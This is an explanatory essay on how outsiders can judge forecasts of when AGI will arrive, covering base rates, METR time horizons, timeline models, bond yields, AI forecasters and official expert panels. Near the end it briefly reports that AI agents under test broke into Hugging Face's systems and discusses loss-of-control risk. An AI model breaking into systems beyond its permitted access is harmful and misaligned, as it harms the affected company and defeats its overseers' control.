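A *base rate* is how often events of some kind happen. AGI has never arrived, so nobody can count how often it does. Tom Davidson found a way round this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), the Open Philanthropy report whose central estimate for 2100 was 20%. Davidson treats each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, as an attempt that could have succeeded. We don't know the true yearly chance of success, so each failure is some evidence that it is low. If someone in 1956 would have given the first year a chance *p*, then after *n* failed years the chance for the next year is:

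1 / (1/p + n)

The chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is:

m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in effect set *p* at one half. After 70 years without success, from 1956 to 2025, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 1 in 72 chance in the next year and about 12% over the next ten. Setting *p* at 1/300 lowers these chances to 1 in 370 and under 3%. This has the same effect as keeping Laplace's rule and adding 298 years of failure before 1956.

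Setting *p* to one half implies that someone in 1956 should have been 91% sure of AGI within ten years, even though one half sounds neutral. Davidson preferred much lower values, around 1/300, after looking at how often people had achieved comparable things, such as inventing technologies that transformed work or proving famous mathematical conjectures. Someone who thinks AGI is more like an ordinary engineering project than a famous conjecture will choose a higher *p*, and they cannot use the formula to check whether they are right.

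The answer also depends on when the attempts began and what counts as a single attempt. Davidson tried counting research effort and computing power instead of years, because the field is far larger than it was in 1956. The table shows how much these choices could change the answer. Its last row assumes that the next ten years will bring as much research effort as the previous 70, and assigns probability *p* to success in the first seventieth of the past effort.

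| What counts as an attempt | Next ten years, p = 1/2 | Next ten years, p = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| Each year since 1956 | 12% | 2.6% |
| Each year since 2012, when deep learning took off | 40% | 3.1% |
| Each equal share of research effort since 1956 | 50% | 16% |

Base rates are therefore better at exposing overconfidence than at producing a date. Anyone who gives AGI a 0.1% chance in the next ten years needs a reason to go so far below every figure in the table. The method also leaves out, by design, what AI systems can do, so it is only a starting point, and Davidson treats it as one. In November 2026, after METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Davidson moved strongly towards shorter timelines (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). Davidson moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, because a shortage of computing power for experiments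 could still slow one down.

### Trends in what AI can do

The trend AI forecasters use most is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 80% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the agent an 80% chance of success, so it measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

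*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has grown faster since 2024, and Kokotajlo and colleagues now put the doubling time at four to four and a half months. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours at 80% success in May 2026. A 40-hour task, roughly a working week, is 3.7 doublings beyond that. AI will reach it around August 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or around July 2028 if it doubles every seven.

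Anyone can repeat this calculation, and it gives much earlier dates than the experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The institute reported that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an even chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Extending the trend from 3.1 hours puts that milestone between October 2026 and February 2027. The panellists may have doubted that the trend would last, or they may not have done the calculation.

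The growth rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans, many of which come from only a few attempts, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain. A plausible systematic error in the human times would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date for a 40-hour task by about five months at the faster growth rate and eight at the slower.

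Equal proportional increases in the time tasks take people are also not equal increases in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So AI systems seemed to improve faster than they really did while they were progressing through the easier range.

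The best systems are also becoming too capable for the test to measure well. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the two ends of that interval are more than 14 months of progress apart.

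### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with full instructions, and a computer can check the results. METR compares the tasks to work that a company could give to a new hire or a freelancer, since real jobs usually depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. It has also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

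In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, which it presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, AI models had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers found none of those tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The six included the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

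In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap by using Epoch's index to estimate horizons for models that METR had not tested. Naam calculated that the best AI would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks by 1 September 2026. This was 133 times the horizon that OpenAI found in its employees' real work (implying about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's. The table extends each starting point to 40 hours.

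| Starting point (80% success) | 40 hours, doubling every four months | 40 hours, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's measurement in May 2026: 3.1 hours | August 2027 | July 2028 |
| Naam's estimate for METR's tasks in September 2026: 26.7 hours | November 2026 | January 2027 |
| OpenAI's real work, autumn 2026: about 12 minutes | Spring 2029 | Spring 2031 |

The choice of tasks changes the date more than the choice of doubling time. Even the date in the last row could be too early, because Naam found that OpenAI's horizon had grown much more slowly since June than METR's trend implies. But the ratio of 133 compares the best AI from any company with the models OpenAI was using, and when Naam compared like with like, the ratio fell to 33. Naam also discusses the objections that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two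 companies. And if employees give AI harder tasks as it improves, its success rate could stay flat while it becomes much more useful.

A forecaster must still decide what length of task would matter. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brought his forecast date forward by about six months. In METR's pilot survey, AI success on open-ended research projects lasting a month would have raised the superforecasters' median chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029 from 8% to 18%, while the AI specialists' median would have stayed at about 20%. Both groups thought AI beating people at day-long tasks would be weak evidence.

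### Models of AI development

Forecasters use models to turn trends like these into dates. The best-known early model is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *biological anchors* report, commissioned by Open Philanthropy. It estimates when developers could afford to train a transformative AI. Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, then used several comparisons with biology, the "anchors", to estimate how much computation the training would take.

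The lowest anchor is the computation one brain does while growing up, which is about 10^24 operations (10^15 per second for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds). The highest is all the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. The anchors in between combine the size of a brain with how much data artificial neural networks need to learn. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible they seemed, then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms would get more efficient and developers would increase their spending. The median date at which training would become affordable was around 2050.

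Anyone can check the price of chips, but whether training an AI is more like a childhood or like evolution is a matter of judgement. Suppose that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and that better algorithms halve the amount required equally fast. The cost of training then falls tenfold about every four years. At constant spending, the 17 factors of ten between the lowest and highest anchors correspond to about 70 years. The result therefore depended mainly on how Cotra chose to weight the anchors. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* records that Cotra's own 50% date for transformative AI had moved to 2040 by 2022.

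More recent models start from what AI systems already do. The AI Futures Project's model tracks *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. It estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need, then calculates how much research would speed up as AI takes over more of it and when that would lead to superintelligence.

The model originally used METR's time horizon for the first step. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, or how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. They prefer uplift, and explain it with a simple version that anyone can calculate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that the gain from AI (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20x. The gain would then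 have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The table changes one of these inputs at a time.

| Input changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4x, as in a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x, the bottom of that range | Spring 2030 |
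| Gain doubles every 3.6 months, as the Anthropic surveys suggest | November 2027 |
| An automated coder means 32x, as in the full model | September 2028 |

The date depends most on how much AI helps programmers today, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR thinks its own study underestimated it, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part and risk working without it. Kokotajlo settled on 2x by weighing these and other estimates. He chose a doubling time of five months partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who sensed that the gain was growing more slowly than the surveys suggested. So even people who build their own models of AI timelines defer to each other about the inputs.

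The full model has 33 inputs, and the three people who maintain it disagree about them. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses only eight inputs, partly because one of the 33 could by itself move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That input controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes sooner than the last. Changes to the model's structure also move the forecast dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an earlier version, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model it replaced.

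The model also failed a recent test. In August 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the fastest progress, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by at least 1.7 times in November. METR published its assessment of Anthropic early that month, and Lifland and colleagues took its findings to imply a speedup of 1.7 times. They then reran the model, keeping only the runs that matched that speedup, and got a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Such an unlikely result is a reason to doubt the model as well as its inputs, and they are still looking for what went wrong.

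Anyone who uses the 1.7 figure is deferring to METR, because outsiders cannot inspect the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much theory it takes to interpret such a figure. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so Cotra estimates that they must improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. If labour counts for only a third, the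 multiple is the cube, or eight to 27 times. Cotra's best guess is about ten, because the work also gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Anthropic's staff report about 12. Both figures could be right, but Cotra's rests on an assumption and Anthropic's on its staff's impressions.

### Interest rates

Sarma and colleagues regard investment in AI as informative because investors have money at stake. But a data centre can pay for itself without AGI, so investment alone does not show when investors expect AGI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a more specific signal in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, which they first presented in 2023. They argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect AI to bring explosive growth or human extinction.

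People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and may want to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. Borrowers would have to offer both groups a higher rate to get their money. A standard model of saving puts this as:

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If γ is 1, expecting growth of 30% a year instead of 2% should raise the rate by 28 percentage points.

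Hardly anyone is certain of explosive growth, so it is more useful to ask how a chance of it would affect bond yields. Suppose a bond is worth nothing to its owner if explosive growth or extinction comes before it matures. A 50% chance of either within ten years would then halve the value of a ten-year bond, and its yield would have to be about seven percentage points higher to compensate. A 10% chance would raise the yield by only about one point. For a 30-year bond, a 50% chance over 30 years would add 2.3 points, and a 10% chance would add 0.35 points.

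Inflation-protected ten-year US government bonds yielded around 2% in 2025. If this theory is right, bond buyers did not put the chance of explosive growth or extinction within ten years as high as 50%. They could have put it at 10%, because the state of the economy and government borrowing can easily move yields by a percentage point. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth in different countries, which supports the link between expected growth and rates, although no country in the data grew by 30% a year.

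The theory could fail in several ways. Most people who buy bonds may never have thought about transformative AI, and the few who have cannot easily correct the price. A trader who bets on higher rates because of AGI in 2035 might lose money for years before being proved right. Someone who expects extinction can profit only by borrowing and spending the money beforehand. People might also respond to AI by saving more, which would push rates down. A programmer who fears losing their job has a reason to save, and so does anyone who thinks that only owners of capital will do well once machines can do the work.

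In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model of saving, lower yields mean that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or became less worried about extinction or less hopeful of extreme abundance. It would be odd for a better AI model to make investors expect slower growth, but they might have expected more impressive models than the ones that came out, or been thinking about who would gain from AI. The result is also uncertain because there were few major releases and other news affected bonds in the same weeks.

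Using interest rates to predict when AGI will arrive therefore means deferring to bond traders and to whichever economist's theory of saving one uses to interpret the rates. Unlike the other evidence, interest rates reflect the judgments of people who lose money when they are wrong.

### AI systems as forecasters

Outsiders could also ask an AI system when AGI will arrive. Metaculus runs contests that compare the best AI forecasters with professional human forecasters on the same events. The professionals led in the earlier rounds, but AI systems have been catching up.

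Outsiders can check an AI system's forecasting record more easily than most human forecasters' records. The system can answer thousands of questions in a day, so luck matters much less than it does for someone like Kokotajlo. Outsiders can also ask it the same question in different ways, such as by asking it to predict when both HLMI and full automation of labour will arrive, which the AI Impacts survey put 69 years apart. If its answers also differ by decades, they will know that it has no settled view.

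But an AI system's good record on questions that resolve within a few months doesn't justify adopting its date for AGI. The doubts about whether short-run accuracy carries over to the long run apply to AI systems as much as to superforecasters, and perhaps more, because AI systems are weakest where nobody can quickly check the answer. In METR's tests, models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. To forecast AGI, they would have to judge whether Erdil or Kokotajlo has the better argument about self-improving AI.

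Developers could try to test long-range forecasting skill by training a model only on text from before 2010 and asking it about 2025. Keeping all later information out of the training data would be hard, and AI systems that know about 2026 could have picked up different forecasting habits from the test model's. But this would be faster than waiting 15 years to see whether forecasts come true, and no one can run the same test on people.

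AI systems also learn about AI timelines from what people have written, including the surveys, models and blog posts that an outsider might consult directly. If a system predicts AGI in 2033, it may have weighed these sources better than any person could, or it may have repeated the most common answer. The system's maker also has an interest in its answers about AI, and could influence them through training without intending to. An outsider could compare systems from rival companies, but those systems were trained on much the same text, and their makers share an interest in short timelines.

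AI forecasters are more useful for the smaller questions whose answers feed into a timeline, such as how much computing power companies will have next year or whether METR's next measurement will stay on trend. Outsiders could score the answers within months. If an AI system did well on several hundred such questions, its answer to the next one would deserve a lot of weight.

### How far the errors overlap

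Agreement among these sources would be strong evidence if they were likely to fail for different reasons, but many of them are not. For example, METR's time horizons are one of the three foundations of the AI Futures Project's model. In August, the project found that all three foundations gave similar dates and called this somewhat encouraging, but most of the rest of the model was the same in all three cases.

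In November they also tried several simpler methods, most of which gave a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. One extrapolated the recent pace of AI progress, another extrapolated the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported, and a third used Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI had automated. If Anthropic's staff overrate their AI, or if the past year was unusual, several of these estimates will be too early for the same reason.

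Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake on a larger scale when they treat surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods. They note that all three have moved towards earlier dates, and take their agreement as stronger evidence. But people who answer surveys or trade on prediction markets read about the computing-power models, and all of them saw ChatGPT.

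Base rates and bond yields share the fewest sources of error with METR's measurements. A base rate depends on the choice of *p*, and nothing that Anthropic publishes can affect it. Bond yields could mislead because traders ignore AI or because people do not save as the theory assumes, and neither problem depends on whether test tasks resemble real work. The case for AGI within a few years would be much stronger if base rates and bond yields also supported it. At present they don't, although neither is precise enough to rule it out.

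An outsider can combine this evidence by starting from the base rate and asking how much more likely the rest of the evidence would be if AGI were coming within ten years than if it were not. To reach 50%, someone who starts from Laplace's 12% needs evidence about seven times as likely if AGI is near, and someone who starts from 2.6% needs evidence 37 times as likely. If both think METR's trend and its findings at Anthropic are together ten times as likely when AGI is near, the first should move to 58% and the second to 21%. If they also think such low bond yields would be half as likely with AGI near, they should drop to 41% and 12%.

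The factors of ten and one half are judgements, and two careful people could easily choose others. But they would be wrong to apply another factor of ten for the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027, because it relies on the same findings. Doing so would raise the second person's estimate from 21% to 73%, before allowing for bond yields, without any new evidence.

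## Whether to wait until experts agree

Two careful outsiders could read all this evidence and still put the chance of AGI within ten years at 12% and 41%. A minister considering a law on AI might therefore prefer to wait until the experts agree.

### The case for waiting

Karnofsky has argued that transformative AI could make this the most important century in human history. Before defending the claim, he sets out the case for ignoring it. The claim sounds wild, and people who think their own lifetime is pivotal to history are usually deluding themselves. The few people who make the claim are similar to one another, and outsiders cannot check their charts and models. An outsider could reasonably ask to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised each other's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change. Karnofsky has sometimes felt this way himself, but he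 rejects the demand to wait.

Waiting often works well. Patients who ignored Linus Pauling's claims about vitamin C until medical researchers had tested them missed nothing. But AI forecasting lacks a mature field's many researchers who can make their name by finding a rival's mistake, and few people check AI forecasts for a living. Acting early can also do damage. Sarma and colleagues give as examples rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't, and rules that stop people from using today's AI to defend themselves. Nobody can count the discoveries that a bad rule prevented, so these harms are easy to overlook.

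### Karnofsky's three replies

Karnofsky first replies that there may not be time to wait. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. If a field needed those 15 years to reach a consensus, the consensus would have more than a 10% chance of coming too late. He asks readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and that climate science did not exist. In that case, it would be a very bad idea to wait decades for the field to emerge before cutting emissions.

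The comparison makes AI forecasting look a little better than it is, because physicists could have worked out that carbon dioxide warms the planet without any field of climate science. Karnofsky's 10% also comes from the small group that the sceptic distrusts, but the sceptic can reach a similar figure from base rates instead. These put the chance of AGI in the next ten years between 2.6% and 50%, depending on the assumptions.

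A consensus is also unlikely to come in time. In the Forethought essay, Toby Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to clear up until transformative AI is upon us, when only the crudest responses will be possible. The years since 2021 support this, because more people now forecast AI full time, with much better data, and their predicted dates still differ by decades.

Karnofsky's second reply is that taking a claim seriously is a good way to find out what is wrong with it. He cites Cunningham's Law, an internet adage that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. When he and his colleagues first presented their ideas to AI researchers and economists, they could not state the ideas precisely enough for anyone to refute. So they commissioned detailed reports and had outside experts review them, and he became more confident in the ideas. If better critics exist but find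 the subject too silly to discuss, he expects them to speak up once the claim becomes more influential.

By itself, this reasoning would justify promoting almost any falsehood, because popular mistakes attract more critics than obscure ones. Karnofsky adds that people should not promote the claim if it seems wrong to them, which rules out dishonesty but does not stop sincere people from spreading false claims.

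Critics can find errors in a published claim before anyone acts on it. Katja Grace, for example, found Armstrong and Sotala's error using only their published data. Corrections can still spread more slowly than mistakes, as hers did. Cunningham's Law is therefore a good reason to publish AI forecasts in full and pay people to look for errors in them, but not to base laws on them.

Surviving criticism is only moderate evidence that an argument is sound. Suppose an argument has a 50% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and reviewers would find such a flaw half the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to 33%.

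Karnofsky's third reply is that people who dismiss every claim without a consensus behind it will never be among the first to act on an important one. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, where people sometimes told him that insisting on randomised trials would exclude some of the best ways to do good, and he agrees. He would accept some risk of self-delusion "in exchange for doing the right thing when it counts most".

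This seems to prove too much. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe can say that their prediction matters most, and the worse the catastrophe, the less evidence they would need. Karnofsky limits the reply to people who have investigated a claim as far as is practical and found no flaw except the lack of consensus. But an outsider who cannot check technical arguments will also find no flaw in many false claims.

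Suppose 100 such claims survive an outsider's investigation and five are true. If acting on each claim costs 1 and acting on a true one averts a loss of 20, the outsider spends 100 to avert losses of 100 and breaks even. The outsider would have a net loss of 60 if only two claims were true, or of 200 if five were true but acting on each claim cost 3. The reply therefore supports acting on claims that survive a serious search for flaws only when acting is cheap.

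### Whether probabilities should guide policy

Such calculations need a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a usable one for human extinction caused by AI. A government that restricts people's freedom must be able to explain why, so it needs more than a forecaster's hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

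One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. People have compared extinction by AI to the extinction of animals, to the industrial revolution and to deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

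A forecaster could also rely on a tested theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how much rarer the larger ones are, so they can estimate the chance of one big enough to destroy civilisation. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it.

The remaining option is to point to a good forecasting record, but a record cannot be used to tell whether someone exaggerates very rare risks. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. That worsens their expected Brier score by only about 0.0001. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% worsens it by 0.01, a hundred times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts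 to tell the two apart confidently by their Brier scores.

The published estimates vary enough to cause concern. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Only part of this argument applies to AGI timelines. Forecasters assign probabilities such as 40% to AGI by 2050, so the difficulty with tiny probabilities mostly disappears. If a forecaster kept giving 40% to events whose true chance was 20%, about 50 resolved questions would usually reveal the error. But nobody has 50 questions that resemble the date of AGI, and there is no tested theory of when it will arrive.

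Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, and treat accurate ones as evidence of skill. They object that AGI forecasts have vague or overly easy targets. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it gave policymakers very little information, because the question defined parity by performance in university exams.

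They have since made forecasts of their own. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal even though both transformed the world. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and his co-authors expected AI to master existing tests by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

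In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that they expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. They also take self-improving AI seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. Their dispute with forecasters like Kokotajlo is now partly about questions that such tests can help answer.

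In AI Impacts' answers to critics of its survey, Grace defends using uncertain forecasts in policy. She argues that every policy is a bet on what will happen, whether or not anyone states the guess behind it. A government that leaves AI alone until experts agree is betting that nothing terrible will happen first. Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than decision-makers' unstated guesses. But she treats the survey's figures as rough, and as a reason for urgent further analysis more than a basis for action.

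Grace is right that a decision made without a probability still rests on a guess. That does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that an official-looking number can hide how little supports it. A government could deal with both problems by publishing its guess and the reasons for it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice also rests on a guess. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

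### When the choice of adviser does not matter

People can sometimes make a good decision without knowing which forecaster is right. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would avert a loss of 20. If the chance of the loss is *p*, the precaution saves 20 × *p* on average, so it is worth taking whenever *p* is above 1/20, or 5%. An adviser who puts the chance at 10% and one who puts it at 40% would therefore both recommend the precaution.

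| Precaution | Worth taking above | Adviser who says 10% | Adviser who says 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, averts the whole loss of 20 | 5% | Take it | Take it |
| Costs 1, averts a quarter of the loss | 20% | Don't take it | Take it |
| Costs 5, averts the whole loss | 25% | Don't take it | Take it |

If the precaution costs 5, the threshold rises to 25%, and the choice of adviser matters again. Erdil and Kokotajlo would also disagree at that threshold if the loss came from an intelligence explosion before 2029, since Erdil gives that about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They would agree about the cheap precaution. A policymaker can therefore make some decisions now and study the forecasters only for the others.

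But the policymaker also needs to know how much the precaution would help, which a forecast of AGI does not provide. In the table, a cheap precaution that averts only a quarter of the loss has almost the same threshold as one that costs five times as much and averts all of it. People who agree about when AGI will come may disagree about whether a particular law would make it safer.

The method also fails when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss would be a million times as bad as the burden of a precaution, the threshold is one in a million. Almost any adviser would recommend the precaution, and people could use the same calculation to defend thousands of other precautions against disasters they can barely imagine. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs anything a believer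 gives up. At such low thresholds, a one-in-a-million chance that the precaution itself causes the disaster matters as much as the precaution's benefit.

Waiting for evidence can be the best choice. Suppose someone trusts the adviser who says 40%, and the precaution costs 5. Suppose also that a test will settle the question within a year, and that a tenth of the possible losses would come before the result. Waiting then costs an average of 0.8 for losses during the year (4% of 20) plus 1.8 for taking the precaution if the test shows it is necessary (36% of 5). The total, 2.6, is about half the cost of acting now. If the year brings no useful evidence and they take the precaution anyway, waiting costs 5.6. People should therefore wait for specific evidence that they expect soon, but not for a general agreement that may never come.

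### Planning for several futures

Sarma and colleagues base their advice to governments on a similar idea. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They want governments to treat forecasts of AGI the same way, by choosing plausible, serious scenarios and asking what each would require.

Kokotajlo's forecast shows why it is a mistake to plan only for the most likely future. According to the Forethought essay, the forecast implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. Someone who planned only for the next term would have a nearly two-thirds chance of being unprepared. Ord also warns against choosing whichever plausible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't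 ignore the risk just because experts think it might not erupt.

Some investments make sense whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Examples from Sarma and colleagues include training officials to understand AI, building the ability to test AI systems, and setting up forums where countries can coordinate. Other policies, such as strict safety rules to be met within a year or two, make sense only if AGI is close. For those policies, governments should write down their assumptions and decide what evidence would make them reconsider.

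They suggest two such triggers for reconsidering any policy that assumes AGI is far away: AI completing software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or AI largely automating more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues want a trigger to prompt a review rather than a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but people argued about what each one meant, and policy did not change dramatically. But governments can also ignore a review, so they should at least decide in advance who must carry it out and how quickly.

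A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Governments can wait for job losses before they pay out more unemployment benefit, but passing the laws and building the offices needed to pay it takes years, so they have to start that work early. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest timelines are right, much of what they recommend will not be ready.

Governments will still need experts to tell them when a trigger has been met. AI companies hold most of the data on how much of their research AI does, and people could measure that share in several ways. But the question is about what AI can do now, and experts on that are much easier to identify than experts on what AI will do in 2040. Outsiders can repeat a test, compare several testers and find out who made mistakes.

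### Official panels

Governments have also tried to create recognised experts. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) had 75 contributors, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The contributors had full control over its content. The first full edition, renamed the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025.

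In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a permanent body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a preliminary report in July 2026. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating members, while richer countries opposed any route for government influence. Both sides wanted independence from the technology industry, but four members have their main job at a large American technology company.

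Regional balance is a sensible way to get governments everywhere to trust a panel, but it has nothing to do with how well the members forecast AI. The two bodies are also not independent, because they rely on some of the same people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, chaired the interim safety report and co-chairs the UN panel.

The General Assembly asked the panel to record disagreement as well as consensus. The panel's report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore know that most members accept most of it, but not who doubts what. A survey such as LEAP is more informative here because it shows how many people hold each view.

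Wording that experts agree on can also hide a contested choice. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, and warns that governments may copy the definition into their laws.

In its executive summary, the panel is cautious about the future pace of AI and gives no year for AGI. It expects that AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, if current trends continue. This forecast relies on a doubling time of four to seven months, which closely matches METR's, so it adds little for anyone who has already taken METR's trend into account.

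The panel was similarly careful about the risk of losing control of AI. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published a brief on the incident in September. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable. But most readers will remember the press release's statement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

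The panel does not recommend waiting for certainty. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to use it. At the launch of the preliminary report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). His advice was a political judgement, since the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

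Official recognition mainly gives the panel authority. Members can make its reports more reliable by checking each other's work and looking for evidence in many countries. But they summarise existing research, so they cannot know much more about the date of AGI than the researchers do. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, can draw on decades of tested climate science, and it spends six or seven years on each round of reports. The AI panel reports every year and publishes shorter, less scrutinised briefs in between. It needs that speed to keep up with AI, but has less time to catch mistakes.

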